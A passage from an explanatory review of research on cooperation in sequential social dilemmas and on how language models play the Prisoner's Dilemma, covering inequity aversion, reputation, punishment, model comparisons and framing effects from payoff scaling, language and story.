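2. The agents then became so good at harvesting that they stripped the whole map about halfway through each episode. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.
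3. From about episode 1,500, they learned to shoot each other to get at the remaining apples. With fewer agents harvesting at any moment, the apples recovered, and the total harvest eventually rose slightly above its original level.

When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often ran out of apples before the end of the episode.

Cooperation would be an odd name for the third phase, because the agents saved the apples by shooting each other. Shooting counts as defection in Gathering, and the agents did it for the same selfish reason. Late in training, agents that used the beam did better than those that didn't, however many others used it. The Nash equilibrium was therefore for everyone to shoot, although the group would have collected the most if seven agents had not fired.

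The total harvest also doesn't show how the apples are divided among the agents. When only one agent out of twelve could fire, it kept the others out of a territory and harvested there sustainably, while the others stripped most of the map. When all twelve could fire and walls divided the map into regions with one entrance each, the first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the rewards for a long time. For this reason, Perolat and colleagues measured equality, sustainability and peace as well as the total harvest, and later studies have largely kept these measures.

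### Cleanup and the dislike of inequality

Cooperation in Harvest requires restraint, while in Cleanup it requires some agents to do work. Apples grow in an orchard only if the river that feeds it is clean enough, and waste keeps building up in the river. Agents earn 1 point per apple and nothing for cleaning, and they can't collect apples and clean at the same time because the river and the orchard are in different places. If no one cleans, apples stop growing, but each agent would rather stay in the orchard while others clean.

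Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, trained groups of five agents in Cleanup and a version of Harvest. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed in both. They then added a motive from behavioral economics, where Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed that many people dislike unequal outcomes. An agent i in a group of N receives

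Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where the sums run over the other agents j. The α term is a penalty for having less than others, a crude model of envy. The β term is a penalty for having more, a crude model of guilt.

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, guilt lowers the payoff for defecting alone from 5 to 5 − 5β. If β is more than 0.4, this is less than the 3 points for mutual cooperation, so neither player gains by exploiting a cooperative partner. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium too, which makes the game a Stag Hunt.

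Hughes and colleagues got their best results with β at 0.05, which would be far too small to change the one-shot game, but their penalties depend on a running total of recent rewards and apply at every step. If three agents have each collected 10 apples recently and two cleaners have none, each apple picker loses 0.05/4 × 20 = 0.25 points per step and must pick an apple every four steps to break even. With α at 5, each cleaner would lose 37.5 points per step to envy. Agents in these games can also give up 1 point to fine another agent 50, so an envious agent has a strong reason to fine whoever is ahead.

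Guilt and envy worked in different games. In Cleanup, guilt produced groups in which two of the five agents regularly did a lot of cleaning. Envy didn't help there, probably because fining a free rider does not in itself make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent among five could deter the others from overharvesting. This was very wasteful, because the group lost a large share of its points to fines.

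Timing seems to explain much of the effect. Agents find it hard to learn that picking an apple now will leave the orchard bare hundreds of steps later. With guilt and envy, the penalty comes as soon as somebody gets ahead. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, the benefit disappeared.

These experiments show that a motive first proposed to explain people's behavior in simple laboratory games can be enough to produce cooperation in a more complicated world. They are weak evidence that people cooperate for this reason, because agents in Cleanup also cooperate when given any of several other motives, including a taste for influencing others and a tendency to match how much others clean. The method also assumes that each agent can see everyone's recent rewards, that a point is worth the same to all of them, and that the designer has chosen the right motive and weight for the game. Guilty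 agents are easy to exploit, and guilt worked in Cleanup only when most of the group had it. A developer who built guilt into an agent would therefore need other developers to do the same.

### Checking the agents against people

One way to choose between motives is to see which predicts something new about people. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), 120 people played Cleanup in groups of five. In some rounds the players were anonymous, while in others they could tell each other apart and see how much each had cleaned recently. People cleaned much more and earned more when others could identify them.

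Guilt and envy shouldn't produce this difference, since they depend only on how rewards are distributed, not on who receives them. The researchers therefore trained agents with a different motive, penalizing them heavily for cleaning less than the group average and lightly for cleaning more. These agents also cooperated when identifiable and did much worse when anonymous.

That match is less impressive than it sounds, because a drop in cleaning was close to guaranteed. The motive depends on information about who has cleaned, which the researchers scrambled in the anonymous condition. A more interesting similarity is that both people and agents shared the work by taking turns at the river instead of dividing it into territories. The added reward did not favor taking turns, but the researchers suggest that turn-taking is easier to discover by trial and error.

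They also acknowledge that the agents do not have to learn that cleaning is what counts as a contribution. Punishment may have played a part as well. In an earlier paper on the same experiment, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) report that players could give up 4 points to take 40 from someone else. It is easier to direct that threat at a particular player when players can recognise each other.

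### Reputation and punishment since then

Recent work has tried to make reputation depend less on information that everyone shares. In *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026), ten agents play Harvest, form opinions of the agents they can see, and average these with other agents' opinions. An agent's reputation falls if it eats one of the last two apples in an observer's view or shoots an agent with a good reputation. Agents with reputations ended with more than 110 apples each, compared with about 50 for ordinary learners.

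The designers still wrote the rules for judging behavior and added each agent's reputation to its reward, so that a perfect reputation gave as much reward at every step as an apple did. An agent therefore didn't have to discover that a good reputation would benefit it later. Wu also assumes that all gossip is truthful, but notes that agents might spread false opinions about their competitors. Sharing truthful gossip with everyone produced the highest total harvest but the least equality, possibly because agents with bad reputations became targets for the whole group. Sharing opinions only with nearby agents kept most of the increase in harvest without making the outcome less equal.

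Agents can also learn how to judge each other. Ren, Li and colleagues (2025) trained agents to do this in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, but they used matrix games between neighbours, where a single move shows whether an agent cooperated.

Punishment has its own free-rider problem, because the punisher gives up some reward while the whole group benefits. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary learners often fail to cooperate even when they can punish. In the paper's method, each agent learns to recognise defection by learning which actions by others harm it most. A formula then sets a penalty in proportion to the harm, and imposes penalties less often if they aren't reducing defection. This produced cooperation in four multi-step games, though Harvest and Cleanup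 were not among them. When the agents could not recognise defection, the group's reward in one game fell from 24.6 to 0.01. But the method largely assumes away the free-rider problem, because the formula decides when to punish and no agent can learn to leave the job to others.

Harvest and Cleanup are still standard tests nearly a decade after they appeared. Researchers continue to add motives, as in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026), which combines altruism with a fairness goal in Cleanup. Others have language models write the agents' policies as code, as in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026). Meulemans and colleagues also tested their learning-aware agents in a two-player version of Cleanup. Much as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents cooperated with each other and exploited naive learners.

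Most of these agents train for a long time in the same world where researchers test them, and its rules never change. In *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the agents are language models that must work out hidden rules as they play. Every team eventually used up the shared resource in the Harvest-like game.

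## How do language models play the Prisoner's Dilemma?

Most of the agents described so far learned a game by playing it thousands of times. Researchers have also tested general-purpose language models without training them on the game. In some experiments the models cooperated more readily than people do, and in others they almost always defected. Much of the difference comes from whether the experimenters told the model it would meet the same partner again.

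### Early findings

In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. They judged the models at least as cooperative as the typical human player. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving when the opponent defected less than 30% of the time, but Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds unless the opponent always cooperated.

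These opponents never reacted to the model's moves, so cooperating now couldn't earn it more points later. Fontana and colleagues had told the models to get as many points as possible in the long run, which meant defecting in every round. Llama 2 also had trouble with long histories. Against an opponent that always defected, it soon stopped cooperating, but when the prompt contained the whole history, it gradually started again, and after round 50 it cooperated every time. When the prompt contained only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting.

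GPT-4 was much less forgiving. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) paired it with a program that defects in the first of ten rounds and cooperates from then on. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the other nine. With payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0, this earned it 90 points, while cooperating in every round would have earned it 72. GPT-4 did start cooperating again when the researchers told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes.

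### Five models, five strategies

The record of a game shows a model's moves only in the situations that came up. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) instead asked each model for its move after every possible outcome of the previous round. Their prompt didn't name the game, but described an interaction with another agent over "several rounds", with moves called L and R and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. It then described one of five situations, either the first round or one of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The model had to answer with a single letter and no explanation.

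Pal and colleagues asked each question 50 times. The shares of cooperative answers in each of the five situations together give a complete memory-one strategy, including the opening move. The table gives the number of cooperative answers out of 50.

| Situation | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 50 | 41 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After both cooperated | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
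| After cooperating alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| After defecting alone | 50 | 1 | 0 | 27 | 49 |
| After both defected | 50 | 21 | 0 | 50 | 28 |
| **Nearest known strategy** | Forgiver | Win-stay, lose-shift | Permanent retaliation | Between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift | Generous tit-for-tat |

Generous tit-for-tat is tit-for-tat with some chance of cooperating after the other player defects. Forgiver, Claude's strategy, has the five probabilities 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. It differs from tit-for-tat only by cooperating after both players defect.

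If one of two cooperating copies of Forgiver defects by accident, they take turns retaliating, as two tit-for-tat players do. But any second accident ends the retaliation, either at once or after one round of mutual defection. With a small, steady error rate, the pair spends half its time cooperating, at 3 points a round, and half retaliating, at an average of 2.5. Its long-run average is therefore 2.75, compared with 2.25 for two tit-for-tat players.

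Forgiver does badly against a permanent defector. It alternates between cooperating, which earns it 0, and defecting, which earns it 1, so it averages 0.5. The defector alternates between 5 and 1 and averages 3, the same as it would have earned by cooperating.

Pal and colleagues call a strategy a "partner" if it cooperates fully with a copy of itself and no opponent can earn more against it than that copy does. A "rival" strategy, such as always defecting, never earns less than its opponent, whoever the opponent is. In an infinitely long game, all five models' strategies were partners.

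Claude's strategy only just qualified as a partner, because a permanent defector averages 3 points a round against it, the same as a cooperator. If the game has a 1% chance of ending after each round, the defector averages 3.01 points, because it earns its first 5 before its first 1. Claude's strategy is then no longer an equilibrium, so it fails the strict formal test by a hundredth of a point. GPT-5's strategy fails for the same reason, and only those of GPT-4o and Llama remain partners.

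In the table, 50 out of 50 mostly means that the answer to this exact prompt is stable, because Pal and colleagues chose settings that make a model's answers nearly the same each time. It is not like getting the same answer from 50 people. The inferred strategy also depends on how much history the prompt contains, so "Forgiver" is not a fixed rule that Claude follows in every game. When Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds instead of one, Claude no longer played Forgiver. If the other player had exploited it two rounds earlier, it defected every time, even when both players had cooperated in the last round.

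### Shorter games and costlier cooperation

Pal and colleagues also checked whether the models respond to factors that should matter in a repeated game. In one test, they added a sentence saying that the interaction had a 1%, 10%, 20% or 50% chance of ending after each round. With these payoffs, 50% is the highest chance of ending at which cooperation can be an equilibrium. At that level, a player with any doubt about its partner would do better to defect in the first round.

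Claude, GPT-4o and Llama always cooperated in the opening round, even with a 50% chance of the game ending, and GPT-5 did so 49 times out of 50. Claude's answers didn't change. Llama switched from generous tit-for-tat to permanent retaliation as soon as the prompt mentioned a chance of ending, but the size of the chance made almost no difference. After defecting alone, GPT-5 returned to cooperation 43 times at a 1% chance of ending but only 9 times at 50%. Gemini changed most in the opening round, where its cooperation fell from 98% of trials to less than half.

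In another test, cooperating cost a player x points and gave the other player 10. The payoffs were then 10 for mutual cooperation, 0 for cooperating alone, 10 + x for defecting alone and x for mutual defection. The threshold from the first section becomes

δ ≥ (10 + x − 10) / (10 + x − x) = x/10,

so as cooperation becomes more expensive, only longer games can sustain it.

Gemini again followed the theory best in its opening move, cooperating 50 times out of 50 when x was 0 and 5 times when x was 9. GPT-5 kept opening with cooperation up to x = 9 but was less forgiving after a defection. Claude played Forgiver at every value of x from 0 to 9.

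When x = 10, each player gets 10 points whether both cooperate or both defect, because cooperating takes as many points from one player as it gives the other. Claude, GPT-4o and Llama still opened with cooperation in all 50 trials, compared with 14 for Gemini and 8 for GPT-5. A player who cared only about its own points would have defected, and one who cared about the total would have had no reason to prefer either move. Claude, GPT-4o and Llama seem to open cooperatively out of habit, largely regardless of the payoffs.

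### The last round

In another experiment, Pal and colleagues had the models play each other with the full history in the prompt. When told that the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. When told that it would last exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected, and only in round 10 of each of its games. Each pair of models played just one game under each condition.

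GPT-5 therefore earned 32 points against each of the other models, which earned 27. If those models would have retaliated against an earlier defection, 32 was the highest score it could get. Two copies of GPT-5 earned 28 each. One copy could have earned 30 by defecting in round 9 as well, since the other was going to defect in round 10 anyway. GPT-5's play accounted for the fact that nothing follows the last round, but didn't extend the argument to earlier rounds. Backward induction predicts defection in every round, and no model played that way.

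The behavior of the other four models is harder to explain. The last round of a game of known length offers the same choice as a one-shot game. Pal and colleagues also tested the one-shot game, telling the models there would be no further interaction. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated in 50 trials. Gemini cooperated in 8 and Llama in all 50.

Claude and GPT-4o always defected in the one-shot game but cooperated in round 10, although the payoffs were the same. A fixed concern for the other player's points can't explain both choices, but a tendency to repay nine rounds of cooperation could. The models may also have overlooked the announcement that the game was ending, or simply continued the pattern in the prompt. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

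### When there is only one round

Many recent models defect in one-shot games. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Their main aim was to compare ways of making cooperation worthwhile, but they first tested the models on four unmodified social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game. They told each model to maximise its own total points, and all except GPT-4o defected almost every time.

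In the Prisoner's Dilemma used by Tewolde and colleagues, the payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2, so the average payoff is 1 plus the rate of cooperation. The six models averaged 1.10, so they cooperated about 10% of the time. Most of this came from GPT-4o, which cooperated in about half its games. Tewolde and colleagues let models assign a probability to each move, and they saw GPT-4o work out that a move was dominant and then randomise anyway to "stay unpredictable". This may be why it cooperated in this study but never did in the one-shot test by Pal and colleagues, where it had to answer with one letter.

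The same six models averaged 1.77, or about 77% cooperation, when they played repeatedly with an 80% chance of another round. The next table shows both experiments. Where it gives five numbers, they are the counts of cooperative answers out of 50 from Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama, in that order.

| | No added goal | Told to maximise own points |
|---|---|---|
| **One-shot game** | Pal and colleagues: 0, 8, 0, 0, 50 | Tewolde and colleagues: about 10% cooperation |
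| **Repeated game** | Pal and colleagues, first round: 50, 41, 50, 50, 50 | Pal and colleagues, first round: 0, 0, 0, 50, 50. Tewolde and colleagues, all rounds: about 77% cooperation |

Whether the game is repeated explains most of the difference between the cooperative and uncooperative results. Pal and colleagues tested five models, and three of them went from never cooperating in a one-shot game to always cooperating in the first round of a repeated game, with the same payoffs and stated goal. Models also don't need to be told to be selfish to defect in a one-shot game, since four of the five defected all or most of the time without that instruction.

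In the repeated game the stated goal matters more, but its effect is hard to predict. Adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defect almost constantly, even though the original prompt already said that the final reward was the total number of points. The models tested by Tewolde and colleagues had much the same goal but mostly cooperated. Most of them were newer, they were told the chance of another round, and all but one wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning probably doesn't explain the difference, since Gemini 3 Flash earned 1.77 points a round with or without it.

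According to game theory, defection is the correct choice in a one-shot game under these instructions. The experimenters defined success as the model's own points, which removes the usual gap between points and utility, provided that the model follows the instruction. The one-shot results without an added goal are better evidence of how a model would treat a partner when nobody has told it what to maximise.

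### Developers and generations

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The opponents included other models and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat and permanent defection, so even a model that reliably reciprocated would have cooperated well below 100% of the time. The models differed much less in games of pure competition or coordination.

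| Developer | Models | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 Mini | 50.3%, 38.5%, 6.3% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash, 3 Flash | 8.3%, 28.5%, 56.8% |
| Anthropic | Two small Haiku models | 39.3%, 39.8% |
| Anthropic | Four larger Sonnet and Opus models | 69.0% to 71.5% |

Affonso describes a fall in cooperation at OpenAI from 50.3% to 1.5%, but this compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, a smaller class of model. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so the data show a steep decline only among OpenAI's small models. Google's rise is more convincing, because Gemini 3 Pro cooperated about as often as Gemini 3 Flash.

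Affonso also concludes that which company developed a model predicts its cooperation better than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation does. Anthropic's larger models do cooperate at similar rates. But OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%, so for those two companies the developer is a poor guide to how a particular model will play. Anyone who replaces a model with its successor should test the new one.

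The models also differed in the last of ten rounds. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in almost every game in round 1 and in about 57% of games in round 10. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games through round 9 and in none in round 10, much like GPT-5 in the experiment by Pal and colleagues. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round.

Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation in itself, but acknowledges that they may just not apply backward induction. Claude Sonnet 4 never cooperated in the one-shot game, even though nobody had told it to maximise its points, which counts against the first explanation. But Sonnet 4 is older than the two Opus models, and testing those in the one-shot game would give better evidence.

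Earlier comparisons ranked the developers differently. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) put older models into evolving populations with ten classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. According to Pal and colleagues, who review the work, OpenAI's models were relatively cooperative, Claude reciprocated but was forgiving, and Gemini exploited cooperative opponents. Both rankings could be accurate for the models tested, since behavior shifts widely between model generations.

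### Strategies in competition

A model can also write a program in advance to play the game for it. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for aggressive, neutral and cooperative strategies. The models described each strategy in words and then turned it into code. The programs played round-robin tournaments, and those that scored well were more likely to be copied into the next generation. This continued until one of the three attitudes had taken over the population.

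Aggressive strategies rarely took over. They did better when the instructions used the language of game theory, and under those instructions GPT-4o was better than Claude at writing effective aggressive strategies. Claude's strategies fell into mutual defection more often when the games included random mistakes. Each model's strategies played similarly under neutral and cooperative instructions, which suggests that the models either cooperate by default or have difficulty telling the two instructions apart.

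Pal and colleagues ran simpler tournaments between the strategies they had inferred from their five models, under 15 conditions. Claude's strategy won 12 of them, or 11 when strategies didn't play copies of themselves. This is limited support for Forgiver, because in the original experiment four of the five strategies cooperate with each other in every round, so all their games are ties. The ranking therefore depends on how each strategy does against Gemini's, which sometimes opens with a defection. Forgiver can return to cooperation after that, while a strategy of permanent retaliation can't. Claude's strategy would have done worse in a tournament with a few permanent defectors.

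Selection among models can reduce or increase cooperation, depending on the game. Tewolde and colleagues simulated users gradually switching to whichever models scored best. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, this eliminated the little cooperation there was, mostly by driving out GPT-4o. In the repeated game, it raised cooperation from about 77% to 98%.

### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

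Li and Shirado (2025) and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, cooperate less than other models and are more inclined to free-ride. Tewolde and colleagues cite these results as a safety concern because developers keep improving models' reasoning. The concern is more serious if reasoning narrows a model's goals than if it only makes the model better at pursuing them.

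When the experimenter tells a model to maximise its own points in a one-shot game, better strategic reasoning and indifference to the other player both lead to defection, so the game can't distinguish between them. Repeated games are more informative, because a selfish player with a good grasp of strategy should cooperate with a partner who reciprocates.

By that standard, some low cooperation is bad play. Affonso used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 in ten-round games, and GPT-5 Nano defected almost every time regardless of its opponent. Against tit-for-tat, always defecting earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Cooperating until the last round and then defecting earns 32. GPT-5 Nano used the best strategy for a single round in a repeated game, where it is a poor strategy, so its defection isn't good evidence of selfish goals.

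Pal and colleagues ran the full GPT-5 model at high reasoning effort, and it did much better. When told to maximise its own points, it still opened with cooperation in all 50 trials and always continued after mutual cooperation. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, never opened with cooperation under the same instruction. GPT-5 also took the extra points available in the last of ten rounds. These results fit a model that is better at pursuing the goal in its prompt. They also mean that more reasoning doesn't always produce less cooperation.

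Comparing different models is a crude test of the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in many other ways. The two versions of Gemini 3 Flash are more alike, and both defected in one-shot games and mostly cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Qwen3-30B, another model without built-in reasoning, also defected in one-shot games. Tewolde and colleagues therefore doubt that reasoning models are a special case. They speculate that developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models, so even a model that answers immediately has picked up the same approach.

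Reasoning could still narrow a model's goals. A model that cared about its partner could reason well and still cooperate in a one-shot game, but GPT-5 never cooperated, even when it wasn't told to maximise its points. A more direct test would be to tell a model to maximise both players' combined points and then vary how long it reasons. If reasoning only improves strategy, the model should cooperate more in the one-shot game as it reasons longer. If it cooperated less instead, that would be much stronger evidence that reasoning changes the model's goals.

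## Do the results reflect the game or its wording?

Tewolde et al. and Pal et al. got different results from GPT-4o in one-shot games, but their prompts also differed, so it is hard to tell how much either result reflects the game itself. Researchers can test this by changing a game's description while keeping its incentives the same. A model that responds only to incentives should play the same way under both descriptions.

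In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) call a description payoff-equivalent to a game if it offers the same moves and payoffs, possibly under other names. Researchers have varied the story, the names of the moves and the language. Changing the units of the payoffs is even simpler.

### Changing the units

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number λ leaves the game as it was:

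if E[u(A)] > E[u(B)], then λE[u(A)] > λE[u(B)];

(λT − λR) / (λT − λP) = (T − R) / (T − P).

Here E[u(A)] is the payoff a player expects from move A, given its beliefs about the partner. Every comparison between moves has the same result, so the best replies and Nash equilibria don't change. The second line shows that the continuation probability needed for cooperation doesn't change either.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' choices are consistent with this. The prompt described a criminal interrogation with two moves, Option A and Option B, and instructed the model to keep its total penalty over ten rounds as low as possible. The penalties were 0 for defecting alone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 6 for mutual defection and 10 for cooperating alone. Han and colleagues multiplied all four penalties by each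 of ten numbers, from 0.01 to 1,000.

They paired each of five models with a copy of itself and ran the game in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. They told each player either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", in all four combinations. They repeated everything ten times, for a total of 10,000 pairs and 200,000 decisions. The table gives the share of cooperative moves, averaged over languages and personas.

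| Model | Penalties × 0.01 | × 1 | × 1,000 | Lowest and highest of the ten scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 45% | 40% | 37%, 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 58% | 65% | 44%, 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79% | 77% | 68% | 68%, 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 48% | 42% | 41% | 40%, 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 81% | 87% | 27%, 91% |

Some gap between a model's lowest and highest cooperation rates would appear by chance. To check whether chance explained the real gaps, Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times. For every model, the shuffled data almost never produced a gap as large as the real one. GPT and Grok cooperated more at larger scales, Qwen cooperated slightly less, and the rates for Claude and Gemini went up and down. Averaging the models hides much of this effect because their rates changed in different directions. The average rate for all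 five varied by 15 percentage points, while the individual models varied by 25 on average.

Grok cooperated in 88% of moves when the penalties were multiplied by 10, 65% at 100 and 87% at 1,000, which doesn't look like a response to higher stakes. Its cooperation rate on the opening move also varied by 76 percentage points across the scales. It hadn't yet seen its partner move, so the effect starts with the prompt.

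### What doesn't scale

Han and colleagues point out that the test scales the penalties but leaves the interrogation story and the persona unchanged, and either of those could also affect a model's choices.

Suppose a player feels that betraying its partner is as bad as 1 penalty point, whatever the scale λ. In a single round, defecting reduces its penalty by 2λ points if the partner cooperates and by 4λ if the partner defects. At a scale of 0.1, defecting saves it at most 0.4 points, so it cooperates. At a scale of 1, defecting saves it at least 2 points, so it defects. The player's choice changes with the scale even though its preferences are consistent.

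A player with a fixed dislike of betrayal should cooperate less as the penalties grow, and its play should then stabilize. GPT and Grok mostly cooperated more instead, and Grok's play kept fluctuating when the penalties were largest. A fixed dislike of betrayal therefore doesn't explain the biggest shifts, though some other mixture of motives might.

The personas also had strange effects. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative. Claude and Gemini switched to the expected pattern at larger scales, but Qwen never did. Over all scales, Qwen cooperated in 7% of moves as a "cooperative" player and 80% as a "selfish" one. Han and colleagues suspect that the story is ambiguous, because a prisoner can cooperate with a partner in crime or with the interrogators. If so, Qwen's overall cooperation rate of about 44%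 is an average of two nearly opposite ways of playing.

Unusual-looking numbers may also be a cause, since much of the change happened at or below a scale of 1. In a small check with Gemini, writing the penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed cooperation by about 1 point, while raising the scale from 0.1 to 1 changed it by almost 10 points. So the number of decimal places alone doesn't explain the effect in Gemini.

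For people, raising the stakes changes more than the units, because ten times as much money is rarely worth ten times as much to them. Even so, Han and colleagues note that stakes usually have only modest effects on people, which appear mainly when the sums are large compared with their incomes. People would see little difference between a penalty of 0.02 points and one of 0.2. Models also vary in how they respond to stakes in other games. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) found such variation among ten models in games where one player proposes how to divide a sum of money.

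Han and colleagues used inexpensive models and a non-reasoning version of Grok. The most capable models may cooperate at steadier rates when the payoffs change, but a researcher would have to check this before treating a cooperation rate from one set of payoffs as a property of the model.

### The same game in other languages

Changing the language also changed how much the models cooperated, and the direction depended on the model. With the original penalties, GPT's cooperation fell from 86% of moves in English to 50% in Vietnamese, while Grok's rose from 88% to 99%. Language also affected how much the scale of the penalties mattered. In English, Grok's cooperation rose from 14% at the smallest scale to 100% at the largest. In French, Qwen's varied by at most about 8 points across scales.

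The Arabic and Chinese results are harder to compare with the others because of a mistake in the templates, which Han and colleagues kept from an earlier study. Those prompts describe the payoffs as penalties but tell the model to maximise its reward. A model that took this literally might try to collect the largest penalty. The wording is the same at every scale, so the effect of changing the units within each language is still real, but differences between languages may come from the instructions.

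*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that cooperation in a public goods game collapsed faster in Vietnamese than in English, and suggests that models interpret early free-riding more pessimistically in Vietnamese. But the result comes from six to ten runs per model, and in the experiment by Han and colleagues, Gemini and Grok were more cooperative in Vietnamese than in English at the original scale. There is no good evidence yet that a particular language makes models in general less cooperative.

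### Business partners and friends

Stories can have an even larger effect than units. An early study, *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024), gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 four games, each set in five different stories. The stories included a meeting between two chief executives and a chat between two friends looking for a compromise. Each model played each combination of game and story 300 times.

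The payoffs usually affected GPT-4's choices more than the story did, but the story about friends was an exception. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023), the study's preprint, reports that GPT-4 always cooperated in that story, whichever game it was playing. The preprint shows the cooperation rates only in charts, from which Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues later estimated the figures. The table shows two of the games. In the Prisoner's Delight, R > T > S > P, so cooperation is the dominant move and there is no dilemma.

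| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma: business | Prisoner's Dilemma: friends | Prisoner's Delight: business | Prisoner's Delight: friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9% | 32% | 19% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 3% | 91% | 86% | 100% |

GPT-3.5 changed least between the two stories in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it mostly defected even in the Prisoner's Delight, where defection makes no sense for a player who wants points. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues point out that a model can give consistent answers simply by ignoring the game. A good experiment therefore also needs changes that should affect play. Claude Sonnet 4 would have failed that part, since it used the same strategy no matter how unrewarding Pal and colleagues made cooperation.

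These three models are old, but the story around a game still affects what newer models choose. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested 14 models on realistic versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, then added the numerical payoffs to the same stories. Adding the payoffs raised the share of choices that matched a Nash equilibrium by 7.7 percentage points and lowered the share that matched the best total outcome by 10.6. When the prompt contained only the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, the vast majority of models defected.

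### Do names affect people in the same way?

People are also sensitive to how a game is presented. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) had American students play the same repeated Prisoner's Dilemma under one of two names. Roughly two thirds cooperated in the first round when the experimenters called it the "Community Game", but only about a third did when it was the "Wall Street Game". The students' reputations among people who knew them did little to predict whether they would cooperate.

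The students may have understood the payoffs and used the game's name to predict what their partners would do. Many people want to cooperate only if their partner does. For them, the game is a Stag Hunt when the payoffs are measured in utility, so a reason to expect cooperation is also a reason to cooperate.

Tore Ellingsen and colleagues tested this explanation in 2012 with a game called either the "Community Game" or the "Stock Market Game". The name affected cooperation when both players moved at once. The effect disappeared when the players moved one after the other, or when only one of them chose their own move. This suggests that the name changed what people expected their partner to do, and didn't simply make them want to cooperate.

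A model could respond to "friends" for the same reason. It could also give more weight to a friend's payoff, or just continue the text the way stories about friends usually go. When Lorè and Heydari asked GPT-4 to explain its cooperation, its answer mentioned trust and the value of the friendship, even though they had instructed it to maximise its gains in a single meeting. They caution that such explanations may not match how the model reached its choice.

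Researchers could separate some of these possibilities by adapting the experiment by Ellingsen and colleagues, telling a model what its partner had already done and then varying the story. If the friends story still increased cooperation, expectations about the partner's move couldn't be the whole explanation. The effect of changing the units is hard to explain by expectations at all, since it is unclear why a penalty of 0.06 instead of 6 should reveal anything about the partner.

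Framing effects in people and models may look alike but have different causes. Some are also more worrying than others. A model that treats friends and business rivals differently may be responding sensibly to the situation, but it is harder to defend one that plays differently when all the payoffs are multiplied by 0.1 or 10.

### Recognising a famous game

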